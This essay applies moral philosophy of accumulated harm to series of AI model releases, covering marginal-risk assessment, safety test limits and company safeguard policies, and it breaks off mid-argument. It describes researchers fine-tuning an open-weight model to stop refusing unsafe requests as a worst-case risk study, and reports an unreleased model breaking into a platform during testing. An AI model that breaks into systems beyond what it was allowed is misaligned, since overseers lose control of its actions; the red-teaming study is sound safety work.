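# Small contributions to accumulated harm: can any single AI model release be faulted?

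## The puzzle of harms that no single act seems to cause

Accumulated harm is harm that comes from many contributions together, none of which would cause it alone. Smog is one example, since the exhaust from several hundred thousand cars can make a city's air unhealthy to breathe, though one car's exhaust makes nobody ill. Overfishing and climate change are similar. Moral theory has trouble with such harms because the usual way to find a wrongdoer is to look for the person whose act made things worse, and each contributor can reply that things would have been just as bad without them. A company that releases a long series of AI models, each very slightly worse in some respect than the one before, can say the same about each release.

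### Two groups of torturers

The best-known version of the problem comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares two imaginary groups of torturers. In the first case, which Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have their own victim. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer then turns a switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but by the thousandth turn the pain is severe.

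In the case of the Harmless Torturers, the same people each press a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. After everyone has pressed, each switch has been turned a thousand times, as before, and the victims suffer just as much. But no torturer has made any particular victim noticeably worse off.

The torturers of the Bad Old Days clearly act wrongly. Even if none of a torturer's thousand turns hurts his victim on its own, together they do. It is harder to say what each Harmless Torturer does wrong, because he gives each of a thousand victims only one turn. But there are still a million turns in total, the victims feel the same pain, and the torturers know what the day's work will lead to. Only the distribution of the turns has changed. If that were enough to turn a grave wrong into an innocent act, any group could make a cruelty permissible by sharing it out widely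 enough. Parfit concluded that each Harmless Torturer acts "just as wrongly" as he did in the Bad Old Days.

Most readers accept the verdict. Explaining it is another matter, because the Harmless Torturers have a defence that is surprisingly difficult to fault.

### The no-difference argument

The clearest statement of that defence is in the work of a critic, the philosopher Adam Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*. His case has one victim, a thousand people and a "discomfort machine". Each person decides independently whether to raise a hand, and the number of raised hands sets the machine's power level. Level zero causes no discomfort and level one thousand is horrible, but the victim cannot tell any level from the next. Nothing else is at stake. The argument that you may raise your hand then has two premises:

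1. If you raise your hand, you are guaranteed not to leave the victim worse off than if you had kept it down.
2. An act that is guaranteed not to leave the victim worse off is permissible.
3. Therefore, you may raise your hand.

The word "guaranteed" means that the argument has to work for every possible number of other people who raise their hands, since you do not know how many will. If nobody else does, you move the machine from level 0 to level 1. If five hundred others do, you move it from 500 to 501, and if all the others do, from 999 to 1,000. Premise 1 is true only if none of these thousand possible moves makes the victim worse off, which Elga calls No Threshold. People believe No Threshold because neighbouring levels feel the same, and it seems that one level cannot be worse than another unless the victim can tell them apart.

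Premise 2 rests on a principle he labels Permissible. It applies only when a person is choosing whether to do an act, only one individual's well-being is at stake, and the act would leave that individual no worse off however the rest of the world turns out. The principle is modest enough that many people who would reject "no harm, no foul" as a general rule could accept it.

So both premises look reasonable, and all thousand people can use the argument. If they all act on it, the victim ends up at level one thousand. Elga thinks No Threshold and Permissible cannot both be true.

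The no-difference argument is easy to confuse with a weaker one, common among non-voters, that a single act has too small a chance of changing the outcome to count. People who make the weaker argument admit that they are running a risk, so one can reply that small risks of large harms add up. That reply does not answer people who make the no-difference argument, because they do not accept that their act carries any risk.

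### The quantity that each act changes

Whether the argument works depends on how the harm relates to what each act adds to. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Suppose 777 people have flipped theirs and you flip the next. The current rises, as it does with every switch, but the victim, who is already in considerable pain, cannot tell the difference. If what matters morally is how the victim feels, you seem to have changed nothing that matters.

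The current and the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere are both examples of an underlying quantity, which is what each act adds to, as distinct from the harm that results. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, makes the same distinction between an "underlying variable" and a "morally significant variable". Nobody disputes that each contributor changes the underlying quantity, but there is disagreement about whether each also changes the harm.

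A contributor might fail to make a difference to the harm in two ways. In a triggering case, harm comes in steps, so most acts change nothing and a few change a great deal. Kagan gives the example of a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. The stock replenishes itself as long as the extra catch stays below some unknown threshold, but one fish too many makes the population crash. In an imperceptible-difference case, there seems to be no such threshold. Each step feels or looks the same as the next, although the first and last are plainly different.

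The same acts can fall under either heading, depending on which harm is being considered. Kagan imagines thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that the wind scatters their smoke over the whole country, and nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. If the smoke is poisonous, there may be some number of molecules at which a person falls ill, and one factory's molecule could bring the total to that number. If the smoke only darkens the sky, it is hard to believe that a single particle ever spoils anyone's view.

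The no-difference argument has an obvious problem in triggering cases. Your fish might be the one that crashes the stock, so you have no guarantee of doing no harm, and premise 1 is false. The argument is strongest in imperceptible-difference cases, where, as Kahn observes, a given act would have no chance of making a morally significant difference. Whether any real case is like that is controversial, and Kagan is among those who doubt it. Writers even classify climate change differently. Kahn treats it as a case with several unknown tipping points, but notes that others treat it as an imperceptible-difference case.

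The focus on pain also makes the imperceptible-difference cases look more typical than they may be. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objected that the example of the torturers and their victims is too tidy, because in ordinary life pain is only one kind of harm. Painless exposure to a dangerous chemical can raise a person's risk of disease, and a person's interests can be damaged without their ever finding out. This is a fair complaint about the examples, though Parfit had anticipated part of it. He mentions a dose of radiation that gives someone cancer many years later, but sets it aside because the victim certainly notices the cancer, even if nobody ever identifies the cause. Only a failure to notice the harm itself, rather than its cause, lends any support to premise 1.

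### Heaps

A run of machine settings from painless to agonising is an example of what philosophers call a sorites series, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the members of such a series must be ordered along one dimension, such as height for "tall" or age for "old"; neighbours must differ slightly or indistinguishably; and the vague word must be true of the first member and false of the last. Philosophers call a word "tolerant" if, whenever it applies to one member of the series, it also seems to apply to that member's neighbour.

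Parfit showed that the trouble with tiny contributions leads directly to this older puzzle. He used a case about benefits, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert in terrible thirst. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart whose contents the men will share equally. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose that a hundred altruists have already poured, and that from then on no man could notice the effect of one pint more or less.

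If a pain cannot ease by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice, then each man's thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. If "at least as bad as" is also transitive, so that it holds between the first and last steps of such a series, then a man who drinks a whole pint is in at least as much pain as he would have been after a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be false. Parfit rejected the first. He thought that people can mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell that they do, just as they make small mistakes about other experiences.

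Even someone who rejects that diagnosis can learn from the chain. Each link may be, or seem, no worse than the one before it, but we can't infer from this how the last link compares with the first.

### From car exhaust to AI models

The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1984), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law Volume 1: Harm to Others*, asked how to interpret the "harm principle", the view that preventing harm to other people is a legitimate purpose of criminal law, so that it could guide lawmakers. Pollution makes this difficult because a lawmaker who asks whether each individual driver harms anyone will find nobody to restrain. Feinberg called what the drivers do together "accumulative harm". Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, reports his definition as harm that many people's actions bring about when no one person's action is sufficient to cause it. Kernohan argued that the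 leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from such harm when it affects the public at large, and that regulators should instead aim to prevent damage to people's interests.

Feinberg's condition is weaker than any claim in the no-difference argument. An act can be insufficient to cause a harm by itself and still make a difference to it. For example, one more car can tip a city's air from tolerable to unhealthy, even though the same car would have been harmless on an empty road. Calling a harm accumulative therefore leaves open whether any contributor made things worse.

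The idea has since reached AI safety. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that smaller disruptions caused by AI could build up to an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and compared this to the slow rise of greenhouse gases. Building on that work, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, define accumulative AI risk as risk that "develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback of user–AI interactions". They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would approve them all, but over many sessions the replies may make other explanations harder for the user to consider.

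Their definition concerns repeated use, where one person keeps coming back to an assistant. The question here concerns repeated releases, where a developer puts out one model after another and the harm could grow even if every user had only one conversation. The two can occur together, and they share a weakness in how they are checked, since reviewers approve items one by one and nobody examines the series as a whole.

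Suppose that a developer's model gives harmful advice in 2.0% of sensitive conversations, such as those about medication or self-harm. The developer then makes twenty more releases, each of which improves on the last in ways that customers like but adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate of harmful advice. Unsurprisingly, every release passes the developer's safety test, since a rise of 0.2 points adds on average only one bad answer in a sample of five hundred conversations. By the twentieth release, the model gives harmful advice in 6.0% of sensitive conversations.

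| Model | Harmful advice (% of sensitive conversations) | Harmful answers per 100,000 such conversations | Rise over previous release (points) | Rise over starting model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 2,000 | – | – |
| Release 1 | 2.2 | 2,200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Release 10 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Release 20 | 6.0 | 6,000 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The underlying quantity is the rate of harmful answers, but the harm itself is what happens to the people who receive them, and it may come in steps or by degrees. An answer that leads someone to take a dangerous dose is more like the fish that crashes the stock, while a slightly worse tone in ten million conversations is more like the darkened sky. The parallel with the torturers is also loose, because two hundred extra harmful answers in every 100,000 conversations reach actual people, even if nobody can say which answers would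 have been harmless under the previous model. And because one developer makes all twenty releases, the example in one respect resembles the Bad Old Days, where a single torturer takes every step himself. If twenty rival companies had each made one release, it would be closer to the Harmless Torturers.

Who, then, is at fault for the rise from 2.0% to 6.0%? There are four possible answers:

- No single release is at fault, because each one left people no worse off than they would otherwise have been.
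- Every release is at fault to some degree, because each added its share to the expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up.
- A release can be wrong even if it made no difference by itself, because it belongs to a set of releases that together do harm.
- The fault lies in the series, in the developer's decision to go on releasing with no limit on the total worsening, and not in any one release.

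## The view that no single release is at fault

The twelfth release in the example above raises the share of sensitive conversations containing harmful advice from 4.2% to 4.4%. Its developer can make a good case for releasing it. Customers prefer it to the eleventh release, and the extra harm is too small for the safety test to detect. If the company had held the model back, some of those customers would have gone to a rival whose model might be just as bad. Most of the increase, from 2.0% to 4.2%, also came before the twelfth release.

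That last point is about fairness, and it is the strongest argument for the view. Suppose one company made the first eleven releases and a newcomer made the twelfth. The newcomer's release adds 0.2 points for the same number of users as each earlier release did. If its release is wrong and the first was not, the newcomer takes the blame for what others did before it arrived. Someone who holds this view can agree that 6.0% is a bad outcome, and even that a government should step in, but denies that any one release was wrong.

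### Three claims inside the defence

The developer's case mixes three claims: the release adds nothing to the harm, it adds too little to matter, and someone else would have added the same harm anyway (replaceability). People easily switch between them, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

To show that a release adds nothing, a developer needs something like the guarantee in Elga's no-difference argument. Passing a safety test doesn't provide it, because a test that can't detect a rise of 0.2 points gives much the same result whether the rise is 0.2 points or zero. The claim could still be true, since users might ignore the extra bad answers, and the philosopher Mark Budolfson has argued that buffers, such as the slack in a supply chain, can absorb small contributions entirely. But the developer would have to show that something like this happens with its own model.

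A developer who says that a release adds too little harm to matter concedes that it adds some. The developer should then say how much it adds and by what standard that amount is acceptable. With ten million sensitive conversations a month, an increase of 0.2 percentage points means 20,000 more harmful answers a month, which is a lot even though it is a tiny share of the conversations. Developers may reply that the new model does more good than harm overall. That is a serious defence if it is true, but it doesn't depend on the harm being small, because it would also apply to a release that did a lot of harm and even more good.

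Replaceability would excuse a large harm as readily as a small one, because it depends on what other companies do. The developer has to show that a rival would have released a model with the same flaw and no better safeguards, to the same users and at about the same time. Checking that a rival has already done this is much easier than predicting that one will.

### Marginal risk

In AI policy, these arguments are usually about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, such as earlier models or rival products. The term became central in a dispute over open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Critics worried that people would use such models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the models be judged by what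 they add to the technologies people already have.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk added by releasing a model's weights. An analyst first specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of the marginal risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the research of the time, they found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

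Assessing marginal risk can count against a release as well as for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts, gives an example of each. In early studies, people with a 2023 chatbot found information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people who had only the internet. Several studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. A rule that considered only whether a model could produce something harmful would treat the two cases alike. Forbidding a model to repeat information available in any library burdens the developer and protects hardly anyone. According to the report, considering marginal risk keeps restrictions in proportion to the risk a release poses, which is why supporters of the method think it is fair.

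But the 2024 debate was about whether open models as a class added much to the risk that existing technology already posed. A developer that applies the method to successive releases makes a new comparison each time, and the baseline shifts whenever anyone releases a new model.

### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

Marginal risk was a direct factor in OpenAI's decision to release its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about the larger model. The first is whether attackers could train it to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. The second is whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Only the second question concerns marginal risk, because the answer to the first doesn't depend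 on what rivals have released.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to answer both questions in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build an equivalent from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0%. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking. They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

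| Test of the maliciously trained gpt-oss | Against the open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Within the noise of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Better, by a statistically significant margin | Worse |
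| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit (average) | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About level |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | No comparison | Worse |

All the models did poorly on the hacking tests. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. On most biology tests, an existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier.

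This is careful work, but it probably overstates the gap between gpt-oss and rival models. The researchers did not give the rivals the same malicious training, so the rivals' worst case is probably worse than their scores suggest. However, some of the confidence intervals are several points wide, too wide to tell a small gain from none, and most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would have to carry out.

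So the study gives fair support to the claim that gpt-oss added little at the time, and good support to the claim that other developers had already supplied most of what it could do. It does not support the claim that gpt-oss added nothing, which the researchers did not make. It also cannot show that another developer would soon have supplied the remaining few points. Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, those points became part of the baseline against which the next developer could measure its own model.

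### Clauses that let safeguards follow a rival's

Some companies have built this reasoning into their rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some describe the level of risk they will accept in terms of a new model's marginal risk. OpenAI goes further in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which states what the company may do when a rival is less careful. The framework covers models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

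The clause concerns a rival that releases a system with High or "Critical" capability (Critical being the level at which a model opens up a new kind of threat) without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area. The stated reason is that the rival's release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. There are three conditions:

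- OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back this up.

OpenAI gave a similar list when it announced the policy in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

The clause is narrower than a general appeal to replaceability. It applies only after a rival has acted, so OpenAI can't relax its safeguards just because it predicts that a rival will. The duty to stay more protective than the rival also prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn. But the clause sets no fixed minimum for safeguards. How far OpenAI may relax them depends on its least careful competitor, and it may adjust again if an even less careful one appears. Much then depends on how the company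 interprets "overall risk". Each adjustment may seem small compared with the risk that exists just after the rival acts, even if all the adjustments together seem serious compared with the risk before any of them.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A 2026 model that gives this help therefore counts as High even if 2025 models already gave the same help. OpenAI's response to the danger, however, can depend on a baseline that moves.

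The clause may not last in this form. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By then an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI's Astra model appeared to be near the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI was still working under the existing framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level.

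### How many months a release brings forward

Even if a rival would have released the same thing, the timing matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Its chart, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 39 benchmarks and shows a gap of roughly one year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the gap as "only several months", citing an estimate from 2025. Two closed rivals may be closer together than that, but the gap between them is not necessarily zero.

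Take six months as an illustration, and grant the developer everything else. A rival would have released an equally flawed model, and the same people would have used it just as much. The extra harm from one release is then the rise in the harmful rate, multiplied by the number of conversations a month, multiplied by the months of lead:

0.002 × 10,000,000 × 6 = 120,000 extra harmful answers

If all twenty releases come six months ahead of their replacements, the total is 2.4 million. Each release does make a difference, because its harms begin six months earlier. A defender can fairly answer that the benefits also begin six months earlier and may outweigh the harms. But anyone who weighs benefits against harms in this way has given up the claim that the release changes nothing.

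Even this calculation is generous to the developer. Estimates of the lag compare models' benchmark performance, which is roughly the right comparison for a dangerous skill, such as helping someone with laboratory work on viruses. But a rival could match a model's reasoning and coding without picking up its tendency to give bad medical advice. Customers who switched to the rival would then have been better off, and the harm to those who stayed would still count after six months.

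The replacement may also differ in how easily its maker can correct flaws. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can fix a flaw for every user at once, but nobody can recall open weights after people have downloaded them. So if an open model is released six months before a closed rival, its effects last well beyond those six months.

### Small risks in layers

The lag is a problem for replaceability in particular. *International AI Safety Report* gives a more general reply, which applies even where each release adds very little, in the same passage that recommends attention to marginal risk. It says that companies or regulators must establish a stable level of tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk. Otherwise they may end up in a "boiling frog" scenario, named after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Developers could keep adding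 minor risks until the technology is unacceptably dangerous, without anyone having decided to accept that much risk.

Let R₀ be the risk before the series begins and Rₙ the risk after n releases. The marginal risk of each release is the risk after it minus the risk just before it. When we add these differences, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Rₙ − R₀, the whole rise. A limit of 0.25 points per release therefore allows a rise of 5 points over twenty releases and 10 points over forty. The rule puts no limit on the total rise because it doesn't limit the number of releases.

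Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who had just found the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, urged developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They warned that a series of releases could bring open models to dangerous levels of capability even if no single one made a conspicuous jump.

The warning has since become more prominent. In the 2025 edition, the summary of the chapter on open-weight models reported a "high-level consensus" in favour of using marginal risk and did not mention layering. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the summary calls marginal risk "one approach" and adds that small increases can build up into substantial ones. However, the chapter no longer advises setting a tolerable level of risk first. Elsewhere, the report says there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

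Layering also weakens the argument from fairness. That argument worked for the newcomer because other companies had created the baseline. When one developer makes all twenty releases, "what already exists" consists largely of its own earlier models, so it can hardly object that it is being blamed for what others did.

Defenders can still reply that the total risk need not rise, because society can adapt. If better defences remove as much risk between releases as each release adds, people are no less safe after the twentieth model than after the first. The 2025 edition itself accepts that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low while models improve. Checking whether they are doing so requires comparing today's risk with a fixed starting point. The evidence so far isn't reassuring. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current efforts to make society more resilient to AI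 are uneven and largely untested.

A defender can also say that governments should decide how much risk the public bears, and that a developer can't breach a limit nobody has set. This argument has some merit when many companies each add a little risk and none controls the total. It is less convincing when one company makes the whole series, since that company could set its own limit.

I think the best answer is to accept the tolerable level and give up part of the view. Fishing quotas work this way. A boat that lands a catch after the quota has run out is at fault, even if its catch is no larger than anyone else's, because its skipper knew the limit and knew that the fleet had reached it. Releases could likewise share a cumulative budget, a limit on how much a series of releases may add to a fixed baseline. No release would be at fault while the total stayed within the budget, but any release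 that took the total over it would be. A newcomer could not call this unfair if the limit was public before it started work. But the view's defender would then have to admit that a release can be wrong even if it adds no more than the permissible releases before it.

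## The view that every release carries a share of expected harm

A developer may be at fault even for a release that stays within a cumulative budget. When it ships its third model, it does not know whether the extra bad advice will hurt anyone. It risks other people's safety, and a small chance of a large harm can be reason enough not to act, even if the harm never happens.

This argument appeals most to consequentialists, who judge an act by how its results compare with those of the alternatives. They therefore face an especially awkward problem if a fisher can say that his extra fish made no difference. Kagan replies on their behalf that the fisher usually can't know this.

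### One chicken in twenty-five

Kagan's main example is a supermarket butcher's counter. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a customer gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. If the butcher ordered a new chicken for each one sold, every purchase would clearly do more harm than good. But no butcher orders that way, so suppose chickens come in crates of 25 and he orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases then change nothing, but one in 25 leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens.

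If a yellow light flashed above the counter whenever the next sale would trigger an order, customers would know when to walk away. Real counters have no such light. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected harm of her purchase is:

1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

That is the same expected harm as if the butcher had ordered one chicken for her. The size of the crate makes no difference, since with crates of 144 she would have a 1 in 144 chance of condemning 144 chickens. She doesn't need to know the crate size, only that the butcher orders roughly as many chickens as he sells, which he must do to avoid empty shelves and rotting stock.

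The general form is simple. Suppose n people act, their acts bring a total benefit g, and one of the acts triggers a total harm of size B. Each person gains g/n for certain and has a 1/n chance of triggering the harm:

expected value of one act = (1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (g − B)/n

The result is negative whenever B is greater than g. So if the group as a whole does more harm than good, a consequentialist has a reason to condemn each member's act. The conclusion is much the same if there are several triggers, each causing part of the harm, because hitting one does less damage but is more likely.

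On Kagan's approach, the 1/n in B/n is a probability, and it depends on what the person could know. Kagan rejects dividing the total harm by the number of people to get each person's share of the blame. If five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough, dividing the total would credit each with five lives, and the fifth could use that credit to justify joining in when he might have saved someone else.

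The verdict on an act also comes before its outcome is known. Most of the acts that Kagan's formula counts against will turn out to have done no harm, just as most drunk drivers get home safely. Kagan writes that consequentialism "condemns" such acts, but he leaves open whether it makes them wrong or forbidden.

### Steps at unknown points

In the earlier example, a developer's twenty releases raise the rate of harmful advice from 2.0% to 6.0%. Suppose that a national poisons helpline corrects most of the bad advice about medicines before anyone acts on it. The helpline can absorb a few more calls, but each time the rate rises by another percentage point, calls overwhelm the staff in one more region and 500 more people a year are poisoned. Nobody knows the exact rates at which this happens. They might be 2.1%, 3.1%, 4.1% and 5.1%, or 2.9%, 3.9%, 4.9% and 5.9%.

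Each release adds 0.2 points, a fifth of the distance between steps, so it has a 1 in 5 chance of crossing one. Its expected harm is:

1/5 × 500 = 100 poisonings a year

Twenty such releases add up to 2,000 poisonings a year, which matches four steps of 500. If the steps were two points apart and twice as bad, each release would have half the chance of causing twice the harm, so its expected harm would still be 100 poisonings a year. Whether the harms of real AI models come in steps is an empirical question. But a developer can't use the steps as an excuse, because if the poisonings rose smoothly instead, each release would be certain to add 100.

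In a pure imperceptible-difference case the same calculation would give zero, though Kagan argues that such cases are impossible.

### Why the place in the queue does not matter

Kagan then corrects his own example. Whether a customer makes a difference depends on how many people buy a chicken that day, not on who buys the 25th. If exactly 25 people buy one, every customer makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered no new crate if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy one, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two for 66, so nobody makes a difference. This is true even of the 50th customer, whose purchase triggered the second order, because the next customer would have triggered it instead.

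A customer's purchase therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If she knows nothing about the total, she should think there is a 1 in 25 chance of this. If it happens, 25 chickens suffer because of her, so the expected harm is still one chicken suffering.

With this correction, blame no longer falls on one release alone. Suppose the series ends at 6.0% and the last step lies at 5.9%. If any one of the twenty releases had added nothing, however early it came, the series would have ended at 5.8%, and the helpline would have coped in one more region. If the last step lies at 5.1%, the series would have passed it even if any one release had added nothing. The chance that the last step falls within the final 0.2 points is 1 in 5, so each release again carries an expected harm of 100 poisonings a year.

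Kagan's butcher looks only at the day's total, so the example doesn't account for releases coming one after another. Suppose the steps lie at 2.1%, 3.1%, 4.1% and 5.1%, and the developer releases a model every three months. Release 3 raises the rate from 2.4% to 2.6% and crosses no step. But if it had added nothing, every later model's rate would have been 0.2 percentage points lower.

| Step | Release that crosses it | Release that would have crossed it if release 3 had added nothing |
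|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 6 | 7 |
| 4.1% | 11 | 12 |
| 5.1% | 16 | 17 |

Release 3 therefore brings three crossings forward by three months each. At 500 poisonings a year, each earlier crossing results in 125 more people being poisoned, or 375 in all.

A safety test that compares release 3 with a danger level of 3.1% will correctly pass it, because the model is half a percentage point below that level. But passing does not clear the release of fault, because the test shows only that release 3 is not dangerous in the way that release 6 is. It does not measure what release 3 did to make release 6 dangerous.

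This argument holds only if the effects persist. If release 4 had repaired the damage from release 3, later models would have been unaffected, and release 3 would have mattered for only three months. Greenhouse gas is a clear case of an effect that persists. The philosopher John Broome notes in *The focus on emissions* (2023) that about a fifth of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air for centuries or longer, and that the timing of emissions mainly affects when the world reaches a given temperature. A flaw in an AI model is easier to remove than carbon dioxide, but the developer has to notice it first, and in the example every release passed its test.

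### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that thresholds exist but denies that a customer's chance of hitting one is close to 1 in 25. He describes Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. For years Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. He will print 25,000 for the next month only if he sells more than 18,000 in the current one.

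One sale could therefore cause Richard to print 5,000 more shirts. If each customer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of making that sale, the expected effect of each purchase would be one more shirt. But given the sales figures, a month with exactly 18,001 sales is very unlikely, so the real chance is far below 1 in 5,000 and the expected effect is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack. Shops sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and many ranchers feed their cattle less when conditions turn bad. In his view, the chance of triggering a harm depends less on how many other people are acting than on how far away the nearest tipping point is, and we often know that it is far away. Someone who knew only the average effect of a purchase might reasonably assume that her own purchase has that effect, but almost everyone knows more than that.

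He is right that Kagan's 1/n is an assumption about evidence, not a law of arithmetic. Hedden concedes this in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* but thinks the assumption is roughly true of most people. Buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, so a crossing is less likely but will usually do more damage. Slightly lower sales may not lead ranchers to cut their herds this year, but lower profits leave them less to invest next year and discourage others from entering the business.

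Hedden also points out that the T-shirt customer has unusually good information, since Budolfson has told him both the sales figures and the trigger point. A person who buys chicken may know that buffers exist but have no idea where they run out, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts know. The expected harm also doesn't have to equal the average for a purchase to be bad. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, a purchase that raises expected production by a few hundredths of a chicken is still bad.

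The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell adds, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that Budolfson's argument works only if other people's behaviour is stable enough to predict. Someone who is considering giving up meat for moral reasons has some reason to expect that others are considering it too, so she can't be confident that the thresholds will stay far away.

This point is stronger for a series of releases than for chickens. Richard's sales hover around 15,000 and may never approach 18,001, whereas the rate of harmful advice rises with each release. If the helpline has enough spare staff to absorb the first 1.5 percentage points, releases 1 to 7 cross no threshold, and release 8 takes the rate to 3.6% and overwhelms the first region. By Kagan's correction, the first seven releases all helped use up the slack, so the fixed buffer delays the harm but does not make them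 harmless.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from a lack of extra poisonings after release 1 that releases of this size do no harm, since the first step in a series may not be typical of the rest. Chappell calls this kind of inference the "First-Increment Fallacy" in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021). Critics sometimes reply that a large-scale harm "emerges" only from the whole and has no parts to assign to single acts. Chappell answers in *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022) that emergent harms are another kind of threshold case, and that the point is clearer in terms of probabilities. If twenty releases together raise the chance of some disaster from 1% to 5%, the separate increases must add up to four percentage points, so they can't all be zero.

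A growing buffer is a better defence. Hedden allows that the expected harm could be very low if the thresholds tended to move away as demand rose, for example because Richard always planned his production to stay well ahead of sales. A helpline that hired new staff whenever calls increased would be a buffer of this kind. The developer would need evidence that the hiring keeps pace with its releases, and somebody would still have to pay for the staff.

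### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Someone who accepts the arithmetic may still dislike the verdicts it leads to. Nefsky compares two imaginary women in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends, and on most Sundays drives her SUV along a scenic highway for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning, rarely travels, and occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods for a hike. Nefsky stipulates that one Sunday drive and one trip to the woods emit the same amount of greenhouse gas, give the same pleasure, and have equally good alternatives.

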